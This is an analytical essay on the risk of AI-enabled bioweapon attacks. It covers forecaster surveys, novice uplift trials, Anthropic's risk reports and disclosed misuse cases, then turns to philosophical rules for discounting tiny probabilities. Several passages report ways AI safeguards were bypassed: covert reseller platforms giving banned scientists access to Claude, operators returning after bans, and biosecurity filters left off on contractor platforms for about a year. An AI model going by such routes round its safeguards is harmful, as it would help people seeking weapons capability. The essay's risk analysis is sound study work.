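Before the results were known, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict them. The median forecaster expected 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group to complete the core tasks. The superforecasters were the most accurate, with medians of 8% and 16%, and the virologists were the least accurate, with medians of 30% and 40%. The groups are small enough that this ranking could be partly luck.

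The institute also asked the same 77 people how likely humans were to cause a disease outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion of damage. Their median estimate was 0.3%, the same as in the institute's earlier survey. A quarter said 0.005% or less and a quarter said 1% or more, so the two quartiles differ by a factor of 200.

Three months later, 65 of them answered again after seeing the trial's results and each other's forecasts. Twenty-six lowered their estimate of the risk, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Among the 15 people who had best predicted the trial's results, it fell from 0.18% to 0.10%.

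That is a modest change for people who had been so wrong about the trial, but a large one would have been hard to justify. The question also covers laboratory leaks and state programmes, and a trial of novices has little bearing on those. And if AI accounted for only a small part of the 0.3%, learning that it helped less than expected could lower that figure only slightly.

The institute then asked what the forecasters would think if someone repeated the trial in 2026 with newer models. If 25% of the AI group succeeded and only 5% of the internet group did, their median forecast would be 0.7%, so a fivefold gain in novices' success would roughly double their estimate of the risk. If half the participants succeeded, the median forecast would be 1.3%. The forecasters didn't expect such results soon. Their median prediction for the AI group's success rate was 7% in a 2026 repeat and 11% in 2030.

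These forecasters said in advance which observations would change their minds, in which direction and by how much, and a laboratory could make those observations in a summer. Bostrom's Pascal makes no such commitment. The forecasters' estimates also ended up much closer together in the second round, but this is weaker evidence than it sounds, because people who can see each other's answers tend to converge whether or not the answers are right.

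### Gains on paper and gains at the bench

Trials that test only written work find larger effects. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) tested novices on eight sets of biology questions and found that those with AI were about four times as accurate as those without. The novices with AI also outscored experts on three of the four sets that had expert scores.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gave people two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, and the consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. According to Anthropic's Risk Report of February 2026, participants with only the internet scored 25%, while those who also had Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, scored 63%. Those with the weaker Claude Sonnet 4 scored 42%. Even with Opus 4, every participant made errors serious enough that the plan would have failed.

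Anthropic's 2026 trial of a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, involved 33 biologists with doctorates. They averaged 0.64 out of 1 with AI and 0.37 with the internet alone. Graders again found no fully workable plan.

The usual explanation for the gap between performance on paper and performance in the lab is tacit knowledge, the know-how people gain by doing a task or watching someone else do it. Both groups in the Active Site trial rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model. Over the weeks, participants with AI came to think it had helped them less, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

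Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, argue that safety assessments rely too heavily on tacit knowledge and on inadequate tests, and so create a false sense of security. One of their examples is a Norwegian ultranationalist who taught himself the complex chemistry needed to build a bomb. The case shows that a determined amateur can learn difficult practical work alone, but not how often amateurs succeed, because failed attempts seldom become case studies. Making explosives also requires different skills from growing viruses.

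The Active Site results give Brent and McKelvey some support. Biologists tend to regard growing cells as a craft learned from a mentor, yet more than half of the novices managed it without AI or a teacher. Most people failed at the later tasks. In one of these, the models often recommended the wrong materials, a failure of book knowledge that better models might well correct.

Hands-on trials have also concentrated on novices. For people with biology doctorates, who dominate GovAI's baseline, the evidence still comes from written plans.

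### Ratings in words

The companies that make the models know the most about what the models can do, and they mostly describe the risk in words rather than numbers. In its February report, Anthropic rates its models' contribution to catastrophic risk from known chemical and biological agents as "very low but not negligible". For novel weapons, which better-resourced groups would make and which could be far more destructive than Covid-19, its rating is "low risk, but with substantial uncertainty".

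Neither rating comes with a probability. "Very low" could mean one in a thousand or one in a million, and whether the risk is Pascalian depends on which. The report also doesn't independently confirm the estimates already described, because it cites GovAI's model for its claim that AI could materially raise the likelihood of attacks. Anthropic had not repeated the planning trial for its newest model, Claude Opus 4.6, so the report relies on the Opus 4 result. The report acknowledges that test scores translate poorly into risk because the company doesn't know how skilled attackers would be, experts disagree about tacit knowledge, and testers have to use harmless stand-ins for the dangerous tasks.

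Six months later, Anthropic revised its rating of the risk in February from very low to low. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) describes the disclosure in the company's August report. From May 2025 to April 2026, the filters that stop Claude from helping with biological weapons did not run on the platforms that outside contractors use to rate and test models. About 50,000 people had access. The February report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface".

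Anthropic used AI to search the 133 million exchanges, and the search flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. All but 62 came from Anthropic's own teams or from people paid to probe the model for weaknesses. Staff read those 62 and found no clear misuse, though a handful of conversations could have served a good or bad purpose.

The 50,000 people who had an unfiltered model for most of a year are far too small a group to test GovAI's assumptions about intent. Apparently none of them tried to build a weapon, but that is compatible with a true rate as high as 60 per million, and GovAI assumes between 0.01 and 0.3 per million a year. The episode is better evidence about the ratings, because a safety assessment missed a whole route to the model for as long as that route was open, and Anthropic concluded that other gaps of the same kind were now more likely.

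The August report rates the risks from known and novel weapons as low, with substantial uncertainty about the novel ones, according to a news story carried by Webull. It also changes the threshold for novel weapons from whether AI could significantly help the relevant groups to whether it could substitute for scarce human experts. Anthropic says its models may already provide significant help but do not meet the new threshold, according to The Next Web. The "low" rating in August therefore describes more capable models than the same rating did in February.

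The August report also gives estimates for novel weapons, which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz sets out in *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026). Each well-resourced group has a 1% to 10% chance of attempting such a weapon, and each attempt has a 1% to 10% chance of producing something much worse than Covid-19. The finished weapon then has a 5% to 20% chance of being used per decade. The overall estimate ranges from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50 per decade. Anthropic regards the top figure, equivalent to 0.2% a year, as on the high side.

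Mowshowitz doesn't say how many groups Anthropic has in mind, but ten would reproduce both ends of the range:

- Low end: 10 × 1% × 1% × 5% = 0.005%, or 1 in 20,000 per decade
- High end: 10 × 10% × 10% × 20% = 2%, or 1 in 50 per decade

The top of the range is 400 times the bottom because each end sets all three inputs to their extremes at once. The geometric midpoint is 1 in 1,000 per decade, or about 0.01% a year. Even the low end, five in a million a year, is above Lewis's threshold, although these are total probabilities of the catastrophe, not just the part AI adds.

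Mowshowitz thinks the figures are too low. He points out that Anthropic believes secret weapons programmes exist, which is hard to reconcile with a 1% to 10% chance that any given group makes an attempt. Anthropic could answer that most such programmes aren't trying to make something worse than any known disease. Outsiders can't settle the matter without a published basis for the inputs. Anyone can criticise the calculation line by line, which they couldn't do with a bare rating of "low", but its inputs are still guesses.

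Outside checks on these reports have been patchy. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reviewed the February report's section on automated research, which is separate from the sections on weapons. A trust that helps govern Anthropic can demand an external audit of the August report but had not done so when the report was published.

OpenAI and Google rate what their models can do. Under the 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model has "High" capability in biology if it could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm. OpenAI applied that label to its ChatGPT agent in July 2025 as a precaution, without definitive evidence that the agent qualified. Google DeepMind similarly uses its Frontier Safety Framework to assess whether a model has reached a "critical capability level". These labels trigger safeguards but don't measure the chance of an attack, which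 also depends on how many people would want to carry one out.

### Five cases of possible misuse

Records of what people do with AI might help with that last question. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes five biological cases from the company's platform. To Anthropic's knowledge, no private company had published evidence of this kind before.

The first case began with a blocked request for help with a grant application. Under the proposal, a military institute would have altered a mosquito-borne virus in ways that could make it more dangerous. Investigators traced the request to a platform that gave dozens of life scientists covert access to Claude from countries where Anthropic doesn't offer it. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operators were back within days, and they later began using more permissive models for questions that Claude would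 refuse.

In the second case, a researcher spent weeks planning bird flu experiments with Claude. Filters on the stronger models limited the researcher to the weakest ones, and Anthropic judged the help mainly clerical. In the third, a customer of another covert reseller used Claude Opus 5 to draft, in about an hour, an entire grant application on the virus family that includes smallpox. The last two cases concerned venoms and toxins, which don't spread from person to person. The filters let most of that work through because Anthropic had designed them to keep novices away from known weapons.

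All of these people were working scientists. Anthropic does not claim that they intended harm, and it says the cases are not evidence that an attack with Claude's help is imminent. But Andrew Weber of the Council on Strategic Risks, who reviewed the report before its release, called the cases "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" in The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*. He may know details that Anthropic withheld, but the published ones don't establish that anyone was developing a weapon.

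The five cases can't be turned into a rate, because Anthropic chose them for being notable and hasn't said how many similar projects it examined and dismissed. The closest figure to a denominator comes from a 30-day search of activity linked to hostile states' institutions, which found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. The five cases also have little bearing on the lone attackers GovAI considers. They are more relevant to the August estimate for well-resourced groups, since they show that state-linked scientists were willing to go to some trouble to get these models.

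The September report also makes the older trials less reassuring. Anthropic says its 2025 models were clearly well below the level at which they could meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous research, but it can no longer say that of its current models.

### Too unreliable to use?

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that governments shouldn't base policy on AI risk estimates, particularly when the policy would place heavy burdens on people who don't share the forecasters' views. In their view, a probability can be based on a record of similar events, which is how insurers price car accidents, or on a well-tested theory, such as the one astronomers use to predict asteroid impacts. Without either, a forecaster has only personal judgement. There is reason to trust that judgement only if the forecaster has a track record, and nobody can build a track record for events that are unique or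 very rare.

They were writing about human extinction, which has no past cases. There is more evidence about epidemics. Natural ones have killed millions, terrorists have tried to acquire biological weapons, and the Active Site trial measured one of the steps leading to an attack. But the objection still applies to estimates of how large the risk is. Suppose, for illustration, that an attack like the ones in GovAI's model has been possible for 50 years. The absence of any such attack rules out, with 95% confidence, a constant rate above about 6% a year. It can't distinguish 0.2% a year from 0.0002%, and most of the argument about Pascalian probabilities concerns rates between those two.

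One defence of the estimates is that they change in response to evidence and so aren't arbitrary. The second round of forecasts partly supports this. Revising an estimate in the right direction shows that a forecaster is using the evidence sensibly, but it doesn't show that the original estimate was accurate. A forecaster who began at 0.0003% could also have read the trial and cut the figure by a third.

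The starting point depends mainly on intent, for which the evidence is weakest because no trial can measure how many people would try to start an epidemic. Thorstad's view that those who claim a large risk bear the burden of proof is therefore most forceful when applied to intent. Researchers have at least begun to meet that burden for skill.

Forecasters have a short, mixed record on questions close to this one. They predicted about five times as many successes among novices using AI in the laboratory as the trial found. Yet most respondents to the earlier survey expected AI to take years longer than it did to match top virologists on a written test. Because these errors run in opposite directions, the record only partly supports lowering all the forecasters' estimates on the grounds that experts exaggerate.

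The forecasters' median estimate of 0.2% would have to be 2,000 times too high for the true probability to be one in a million. Errors that large are possible for rare events, since people find it hard to tell one very small probability from another. But nobody has shown an error of that size here, and the error found in the trial was a factor of five. A smaller error would be enough to bring the risk added by AI down to one in a million. If AI accounted for a tenth of the 0.2%, the estimate of that added risk would have to be 200 times too high.

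Unreliable forecasts can also justify a higher estimate, because averaging over the plausible values gives a higher figure than the median, as it does with GovAI's ranges. It is hard for sceptics to bring an average down, as the first round of the follow-up survey shows. Even if the most sceptical quarter of the group had forecast exactly zero, and every other forecast had been as low as the quartiles and the median permit, the average would still have been about 0.33%. A sceptic has to argue that the high forecasts are wrong, not just that forecasts vary.

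The unreliability matters when deciding how much to spend. If each outbreak kills 100,000 people, the lower quartile of that first round, 0.005% a year, implies five expected deaths a year, worth about $44 million at the US price per death. The upper quartile, 1% a year, implies 1,000 deaths, worth nearly $9 billion. A safeguard that cost $1 billion a year would be well worth the money at the higher figure if it prevented even a fifth of the outbreaks, but at the lower figure its cost would far exceed its benefit even if it prevented all of them.

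## Rules for ignoring small probabilities, applied to these estimates

Someone who accepts the figure of 0.005% a year might want to ignore the risk instead of working out how much to spend on it. Probability discounting covers any rule that allows this, either by ignoring sufficiently small probabilities or by giving them less than proportional weight. The idea dates from the eighteenth century, and some philosophers have revived it as a way to avoid fanaticism. It is hard to say whether any of these rules is defensible, but they mostly wouldn't remove the main estimates for AI-enabled epidemics, because those estimates are too large.

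### Why ignore a small probability?

Tarsney (2023), in *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, imagines a choice between a hundred happy years for certain and a gamble with a one-in-a-googol (10<sup>-100</sup>) chance of an even better life and otherwise instant death. Most people would take the hundred years, no matter how wonderful the better life would be. A fanatic has to say that some life would be good enough to justify the gamble. A fanatic about losses has to accept a terrible outcome for certain to avoid a one-in-a-googol chance of something sufficiently worse.

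Monton (2019), in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*, adds that people who gamble this way will probably end up poor and close to death for no good reason. Maximising expected value works well over a long series of gambles because the wins and losses average out, but nobody lives long enough for that to happen with one-in-a-quadrillion gambles. Wilkinson (2020), in *In defense of fanaticism*, replies that this argument is weaker for moral choices, because how well the world goes depends on the decisions of countless people, and across that many decisions some of the unlikely gambles succeed.

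Biosecurity resembles Wilkinson's case more than Monton's. If a government faced 1,000 unrelated dangers, each with a 0.005% annual chance of happening, and ignored them all, it would have about a 5% chance each year of suffering at least one of them.

The other main reason for discounting is the St Petersburg game. Someone flips a coin until it lands heads, and if that takes *n* flips, the game saves 2<sup>*n*</sup> lives. There is a 1/2 chance of saving two lives, a 1/4 chance of saving four, and so on. Each possibility adds one life to the expected value, and there are infinitely many, so the expected value is infinite. Someone who maximises expected value would therefore give up a guarantee of saving a million lives to play once, although the chance of saving more than 1,000 is only one in 512.

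Every prize in the game is finite, so the game is supposedly worth more than any of them. *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) shows that all fanatics face this problem, even those who reject expected value. For any prize, fanaticism guarantees a second prize so good that a 1/2 chance of it is better than getting the first for certain, a third so good that a 1/4 chance of it is better than getting the second for certain, and so on. A game that offers these prizes at these odds is better than any prize it can pay out.

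*In Defence of Moderation* (Barrett 2024) describes how to exploit a fanatic with this kind of game. She holds a ticket for a St Petersburg game with money prizes, and she values money in proportion to the amount. She pays a small fee to swap her ticket for one to a separate game with slightly larger prizes. Someone then plays the second game and tells her what she has won. Her winnings are finite, whatever the amount, so she will pay any finite sum to get her first ticket back. Philosophers call this a money pump, which is a series of trades that each look like an improvement to the person making them but together leave her worse off than if she had made none.

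### The case for counting every probability

The main argument for fanaticism starts from trades that almost anyone would accept. In Beckstead and Thomas's version, a dying person has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for one with a 99.9% chance of giving ten years, then for one with a 99.8% chance of giving 100 years. Each swap multiplies the years by ten and reduces the probability by a thousandth of its current value. After 50,000 swaps, the person has a ticket for 10<sup>50,000</sup> years, with less than one chance in 10<sup>21</sup> of working.

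Beckstead and Thomas conclude that every theory has one of three unattractive features. It can be timid, which means that at some point a tiny drop in probability outweighs any increase in the prize. It can be reckless, their word for fanatical. Or it can reject transitivity, the principle that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C.

The argument also works for disasters. Suppose we start with 1,000 certain deaths, then repeatedly multiply the deaths by ten and reduce the probability by a thousandth. Someone might think that the last gamble, a minute chance of an immense death toll, is no worse than the 1,000 certain deaths. If she accepts transitivity, she must also think that at some step a disaster that kills ten times as many people, and is almost as likely, is no worse than the one before it. Beckstead and Thomas find timidity even less plausible for losses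 than for gains, because additional suffering doesn't seem to matter less as the total rises. This is a problem for anyone who wants to discount the risk of an epidemic, since the outcomes are losses.

Barrett answers that the boundary between probabilities that matter and those that don't is vague. Removing one grain of sand never seems to stop a heap from being a heap, yet a single grain isn't a heap. Similarly, no single swap seems to make a probability negligible, yet one chance in 10<sup>21</sup> is negligible and 99.9% isn't. Wilkinson, who defends fanaticism, concedes that rejecting one of the swaps may seem a minor drawback, even if nobody can say which one to reject.

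Wilkinson also argues that nobody should trust their intuitions about small probabilities. In one experiment, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a 1-in-100 chance of a false match as on evidence with a 1-in-1,000,000 chance. In another, many respondents thought an operation with a 1% chance of permanent harm was no worse than one with no risk.

These findings are directly relevant to GovAI's scenario with capable AI, in which the yearly chance of an epidemic is also about 1%. If people instinctively treat 1% as zero, their feeling that the risk is too small to bother with is poor evidence that it is. We can infer much less from the experiments about one chance in 10<sup>21</sup>. Barrett reports that his own objection to fanaticism gets stronger the more he thinks about it, which doesn't usually happen when someone points out a simple mistake about probability.

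### Thresholds on outcomes

The oldest rule is to treat any outcome less likely than some threshold as impossible. Nicolaus Bernoulli, a Swiss mathematician, suggested in a letter of 1714 that very improbable cases "must be neglected and assumed to be zero", in Monton's translation. A variant applies the threshold to states of the world, meaning the circumstances that determine each choice's outcome.

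Barrett lists three thresholds that people have proposed. The naturalist Buffon suggested 1 in 10,000 in 1777, and the mathematician Condorcet suggested 1 in 144,768 in 1785. Both based their figures on everyday risks that people routinely ignore. Monton's suggestion is far lower, at 1 in two quadrillion (2 × 10<sup>15</sup>). It makes the St Petersburg game worth about 50 lives, since about 50 of the possible results are likely enough to count and each contributes one life. (Barrett makes it 46.)

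The philosopher Nicholas Smith defends a rule of this kind because real people can't calculate with unlimited precision and so must be allowed to treat a very small probability as zero. But according to Wilkinson, Smith prefers a version with a varying threshold. If a choice has a finite number of possible outcomes, the threshold is lower than the probability of the least likely one. This version deals with the St Petersburg game, which has infinitely many outcomes, but it doesn't allow anyone to ignore any epidemic on a finite list of possible ones.

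The table applies Buffon's and Condorcet's thresholds to some of the estimates. The ten-year figures assume that the yearly risk stays constant.

| Estimate | One year | Ten years | Threshold of 1 in 10,000 | Threshold of 1 in 144,768 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GovAI, with capable AI | 1.0% | 9.6% | Kept | Kept |
| Follow-up survey, median after the laboratory trial | 0.2% | 2.0% | Kept | Kept |
| GovAI, baseline | 0.15% | 1.5% | Kept | Kept |
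| Follow-up survey, lower quartile before the results | 0.005% | 0.05% | Dropped over one year, kept over ten | Kept |
| Anthropic, novel weapons, low end | 0.0005% | 0.005% | Dropped | Dropped over one year, kept over ten |
| GovAI, baseline with every input at its low end | 0.0003% | 0.003% | Dropped | Dropped over one year, kept over ten |

Every figure in the table is too high to ignore under Monton's threshold. Even Buffon's threshold, the highest of the three, is one-fifteenth of GovAI's baseline. To dismiss the main estimates using any of these thresholds, a critic would first have to argue from the evidence that the estimates are much too high.

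A sceptic who thinks 0.005% is the most plausible figure may not be able to use Buffon's threshold to dismiss the risk either. Suppose she is 98% confident in 0.005% but gives a 2% chance to 0.3%, the median in both surveys. Her overall probability is 0.98 × 0.005% + 0.02 × 0.3%, or about 0.011%, which is above the threshold. She can ignore the risk under this threshold only if she is almost certain that most of the forecasters are wrong.

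A risk that passes the threshold doesn't justify unlimited spending. The EA Forum post *Strong longtermism is subject to worries about fanaticism* accepts that wearing a seatbelt isn't fanatical but denies that this justifies arbitrary sacrifices at one-in-a-million odds.

The main defect of a threshold on outcomes is that the result depends on how someone divides up the possibilities. If "an epidemic this year" counts as one outcome, its probability is 0.15% and Buffon's threshold keeps it. If epidemics that start in different weeks count as separate outcomes, each has a probability of about 0.003% and the threshold removes all 52, even though the danger is the same. Dividing epidemics by virus, country or exact death toll could have the same effect.

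If outcomes are divided finely enough, every one of them falls below the threshold, including those in which nothing goes wrong. Discounters have tried to fix this by ignoring only outcomes that are far less likely than the most likely one, or by ignoring the least likely outcomes up to a fixed total probability. Both rules always leave some outcomes to consider, but which ones they leave still depends on how finely the outcomes are divided. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, argues that any rule for ignoring improbable states has this problem.

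A threshold can also violate dominance, the principle that one option is better than another if it is at least as good whatever happens and better in at least one case. A company might offer a ministry a free stockpile of vaccine that would save a million lives in an epidemic. If the ministry treats the epidemic as impossible, it has no reason to prefer accepting the vaccine to refusing it. Monton allows dominance to break ties like this one. But if the vaccine costs £1 to deliver, there is no longer a tie, and the ministry turns it down.

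### Cutting off the tails

Tail discounting ranks an option's outcomes from worst to best and ignores the very worst and very best, up to a fixed probability at each end. The ranking avoids the problem of division. With a threshold of 0.01%, an outcome is in the bad tail if the chance of something at least that bad is below 0.01%, and in the good tail if the chance of something at least that good is below 0.01%. To compare two options, a tail discounter calculates the expected value of each, assuming the outcome falls in neither tail. She uses the tails only to break ties, which is enough to satisfy dominance.

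If the risk of an epidemic in a given year is GovAI's baseline of 0.15%, and nothing else that might happen would be as bad, then ignoring the worst 0.01% of possibilities removes the deadliest fifteenth of the possible epidemics (0.01 ÷ 0.15). The other fourteen-fifteenths still count.

Expected deaths fall by much more than one-fifteenth. The lognormal curve that fits GovAI's range has a median of 1 million deaths and a mean of about 2.7 million. On that curve, the deadliest fifteenth of epidemics each kill more than about 8 million people, and together they account for 46% of expected deaths. Leaving them out lowers the yearly figure from about 4,000 to about 2,200. That would matter for setting a budget, but 2,200 expected deaths a year is still far too many to ignore.

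In GovAI's scenario with capable AI, the yearly risk is 1.0%, so the same rule removes only the deadliest 1% of epidemics. Expected deaths fall from about 26,600 to about 21,900 a year, and the increase due to AI falls by only about an eighth, from 22,600 to 19,800. AI's relative effect is larger after discounting, because it multiplies expected deaths by ten instead of nearly seven.

These results depend on measuring the risk over one year. Over a century at a constant 0.15% a year, the chance of at least one epidemic is about 14%. Ignoring the worst 0.01% of possible centuries removes only about one in 1,400 of the centuries with an epidemic and roughly 4% of expected deaths. Over a month, the chance of an epidemic is about 0.0125%, so the rule removes four-fifths of epidemics, and over a week it removes all of them.

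| Period | Chance of an epidemic | Share removed by ignoring the worst 0.01% |
|---|---|---|
| One week | 0.003% | All |
| One month | 0.0125% | Four-fifths |
| One year | 0.15% | One-fifteenth |
| One century | 14% | About one in 1,400 |

Someone who applied the rule to each week separately would therefore ignore epidemics for a hundred years, while someone who applied it once to the whole century would take them almost fully into account. Applied to a single year, the rule ignores the sceptic's 0.005% entirely. Over a century, that probability adds up to 0.5%, and the rule ignores only a fiftieth of it. Expected value doesn't have this problem, because the expected deaths in each year add up to the expected deaths for the century.

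Using the period that the decision covers doesn't fully solve this. A legislature that renewed a law every year, instead of passing it once for ten years, would have less reason to pass it, even though the law would prevent the same epidemics.

Whether the rule ignores the risk of an epidemic also depends on unrelated dangers. Suppose there is a 0.02% chance each year of a war that would kill more people than any epidemic. The worst 0.01% of possibilities now consists entirely of wars, so the rule no longer removes any epidemics. The sceptic's 0.005% risk, which the rule had let her ignore, now counts in full, and she should start preparing for epidemics because a war has become possible. Wilkinson raises a more extreme version of this objection, that non-fanatics must let remote events, even those in ancient Egypt, affect their choices.

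Tail discounting is also open to money pumps. Barrett imagines two boxes, with a 10% chance that both are winners and a 90% chance that both are losers. If they are winners, the risky box is equally likely to contain $1 million or nothing, and the safe one contains $1,000. If they are losers, the risky box contains $20 and the safe one $10. With a threshold just above 5% (unrealistically high, to keep the numbers simple), a tail discounter ignores the 5% chance of $1 million and prefers the safe box. But once she finds out whether the boxes are winners, she prefers the risky one either way. She will pay for the safe box and then pay again to exchange it for the risky box, which she could have had for free at the start.

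### Small differences in probability

Tail discounting often fails to discount the choices that people object to as fanatical. Barrett gives the example of speculative research with a 10<sup>-18</sup> chance of creating an enormous number of happy lives. If those lives would otherwise have no chance of existing, a tail discounter ignores the research. But if they already have a 1% chance of existing anyway, they are no longer in the tail, and the extra 10<sup>-18</sup> chance can again outweigh saving a thousand people for certain.

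Tarsney argues that most real choices have this form. For example, a voter's favoured candidate already has a reasonable chance of winning, and one vote raises it slightly. The same is true of epidemics. GovAI's estimate of the baseline risk is well above 0.01%, so a tail discounter has to give roughly proportional weight to any reduction in it, even a reduction of one in a trillion.

Barrett's preferred rule applies tail discounting to the difference a choice makes, meaning how much better or worse things would go, in each way the world might be, than if the person had done nothing. With a threshold of 1 in 10,000, the safeguard in the earlier illustration still counts, because it has a 1 in 1,200 chance of preventing an epidemic in a given year, but the analyst's 1 in 1.2 million chance does not.

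A related rule, quantile discounting, ranks each option's possible results from worst to best and compares the options at each percentile. If the first option is better across a range of percentiles narrower than some threshold, and the second is better across a range wider than another threshold, the rule selects the second. The two rules can give different answers about a policy that prevents an epidemic in some circumstances and causes an equally bad one in others that are just as likely. Barrett's rule counts both effects as differences, but under quantile discounting they cancel out because the overall chance of an epidemic stays the same.

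Both rules can lead people to make circular choices. Suppose 30 safeguards are available, each costing $100 million a year and cutting the annual risk of an epidemic by 0.005 percentage points. Together they would reduce the risk from 0.15% to zero. Suppose also that every epidemic would kill exactly 2.5 million people. Each safeguard then prevents 125 expected deaths a year, worth about $1.1 billion at the US price per death, so all 30 are well worth their cost by ordinary cost-benefit reasoning.

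With a threshold of 0.01%, a government that uses either rule rejects each safeguard when it considers them one at a time, because the cost is certain and a 0.005% chance of preventing an epidemic is too small to count. If all 30 are already in place, the government will cancel them one by one, saving $100 million each time, until none are left. But it will then buy all 30 as a package, because the package's 0.15% chance of preventing an epidemic is above the threshold. Its preferences form a cycle, so a lobbyist who charged a small fee for each change could collect fees indefinitely. Barrett accepts that his own rule has this defect.

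Under quantile discounting, whether the government ignores a small reduction in risk also depends, oddly, on whether all epidemics have the same death toll. If death tolls vary, a slightly lower chance of an epidemic makes the outcome a little better at every percentile where one occurs. The safeguard then improves the outcome across up to 0.15% of the range instead of 0.005%, so the rule no longer rejects it.

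Tarsney proves that circular preferences like these are hard to avoid. They arise under any rule by which some sure improvement always beats a sufficiently small shift in probability, whatever the stakes and the starting probability. The proof assumes that every outcome could be at least slightly better and that people always prefer a better certain outcome to a worse one. According to Cibinel (2023), any precise method of ignoring small probabilities leads either to circular preferences or to verdicts much like those of fanaticism, even if the threshold varies with the context.

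A government could avoid the circle by judging its biosecurity measures as a package, but somebody would have to decide what belongs in the package, which brings back the problem of division. A finance ministry that wanted to reject a safeguard could evaluate it alone, and a health ministry that wanted to fund it could add it to a larger programme.

### Capping how much an outcome can count

Bounded utility leaves the probabilities unchanged and limits the weight that any outcome can get in a decision. A worse outcome always gets more weight, but the increases get smaller and the weight never passes a fixed limit, *B*. One formula with this property gives *d* deaths a weight of *B* × (1 − e<sup>−*d*/*B*</sup>).

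With a cap of 1 billion, an epidemic that kills 2.5 million people has a weight of 2.497 million, so the cap makes almost no difference. Even with a cap of 10 million, its weight is 2.2 million. At a probability of 0.15% a year, that is about 3,300 expected deaths a year instead of 3,750. A cap makes far more difference to extinction, because it can prevent an astronomical number of future lives from dominating the calculation.

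Bounded utility is the standard answer to the St Petersburg game, and people who use it consistently can avoid money pumps. Its main defect appears near the limit. With a limit of 10 million, 50 million certain deaths have a weight of 9.93 million. A 99% chance that all 8 billion people die, with a 1% chance that nobody does, has a weight of only 9.90 million. Someone who used this formula would therefore choose a 99% chance of human extinction over the certain deaths of 50 million people. Raising the limit only moves the problem to larger disasters.

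The result also depends on which deaths the total includes. Suppose the limit is 1 billion and the total includes 5 billion deaths from past plagues and famines. A new epidemic that killed 2.5 million people would then have a weight of only about 17,000. The case for vaccines would therefore change if historians revised their estimates of how many people died in the Middle Ages. Beckstead and Thomas make the same objection using events in distant galaxies. Counting only the deaths that a decision might affect would avoid the objection, but it requires a reason why the same number of deaths should matter less when they happen together than when they are split across separate decisions.

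Like tail discounting, bounded utility does not always prevent small differences in probability from dominating a choice. Tarsney points out that if someone expects the future to go very well, their utility is already near its upper limit in most of the cases they consider. A further benefit in those cases adds almost nothing, so they may prefer a tiny reduction in the risk of catastrophe to a large and certain improvement.

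### Moderation or permission

Barrett doesn't claim that any of these rules is free of problems. He defends moderation, his word for rejecting fanaticism, by arguing that fanatics have problems at least as serious. Someone who discounts small probabilities may lose money to a money pump many times, but only a limited amount on each trade, whereas a fanatic will pay any finite sum in a single trade to get her St Petersburg ticket back.

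He makes a similar reply to the complaint about ancient Egypt. That complaint relies on separability, the principle that adding the same background to two options shouldn't change which is better. Another widely accepted principle, stochastic dominance, is that one option is better than another if it is at least as likely to reach every level of value and more likely to reach some. The philosopher Jeffrey Russell showed that if there is no limit to how good outcomes can be, the two principles conflict in games like St Petersburg, whether or not anyone discounts small probabilities. Fanatics therefore can't satisfy both principles either. They can accept separability only for finite cases, but Barrett sees no good reason to accept this weaker version while rejecting the full one.

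Barrett convincingly answers people who think that consistency requires fanaticism. His argument is less useful for choosing a threshold, because he leaves the threshold vague and says only that some probabilities are clearly small enough to ignore. The sceptic's 0.005% a year might fall below such a threshold, but it is hard to see how 0.15% could, since, as Lewis noted, people routinely guard against much smaller risks.

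Tarsney recommends a position between fanaticism and its opposite. On his view, rationality permits people to let tiny probabilities of enormous stakes outweigh a sure good, but does not require it. They may have no settled preference between the gamble and the sure good. Two officials who agree on all the facts about a one-in-a-trillion chance of preventing extinction could therefore make different choices without either being irrational.

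This permission has limits. People with no settled preference still have to avoid combinations of choices that leave them worse off than another combination would, and uncertainty about parts of the world they can't affect may push them closer to maximizing expected value than they would like. The permission is also of little use to someone who wants to ignore a 0.15% annual chance of an epidemic that kills millions, because that requires either a threshold at least fifteen times Buffon's or a cap so low that a few million deaths come close to it.

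## How much of the expected harm comes from extinction scenarios

An epidemic that kills a few million people leaves more than 99.9% of humanity alive. Comparisons with Pascal usually concern human extinction, which is much less likely but has stakes that some philosophers consider astronomical. If the case for guarding against AI-enabled attacks depended on the risk of extinction, those comparisons would have some force, even though an epidemic is not extremely unlikely.

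### How deadly an epidemic might be

GovAI bases its average of 2.5 million deaths per epidemic on natural outbreaks, and its sources give different figures. A study of epidemics since 1600 gives an average of 2.2 million deaths for each year an epidemic lasts. A later study, which uses modern data and leaves out the most extreme possibilities, gives 1.5 million. A study of influenza in the twentieth century gives about 20 million per pandemic. Apart from the influenza study, most estimates of the average are between 1 million and 4.5 million deaths per epidemic.

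Much of that average comes from a small chance of an enormous epidemic. Without epidemics that kill more than 100 million people, the range drops to 0.4 million to 1.1 million. Comparing the ends of the two ranges suggests that these epidemics account for roughly 60% to 75% of expected deaths. Each would kill at least five times as many people as Covid-19, which caused about 20 million excess deaths in three years.

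Forecasters, and especially biosecurity experts, think that human-caused epidemics of this size are far rarer than the historical data imply. GovAI suggests that designing such a virus may be much harder than waiting for nature to produce one. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, most teams calculated that a disease has killed more than 1% of humanity within five years about once every 300 years. The median forecasts for natural diseases were also below that rate, according to Williams, who co-wrote a summary of the tournament's biology results. Forecasters pointed to vaccines, antibiotics and better general health as reasons why history could mislead. One team added that many of the worst epidemics struck people with no previous exposure to the disease, as smallpox did in the Americas.

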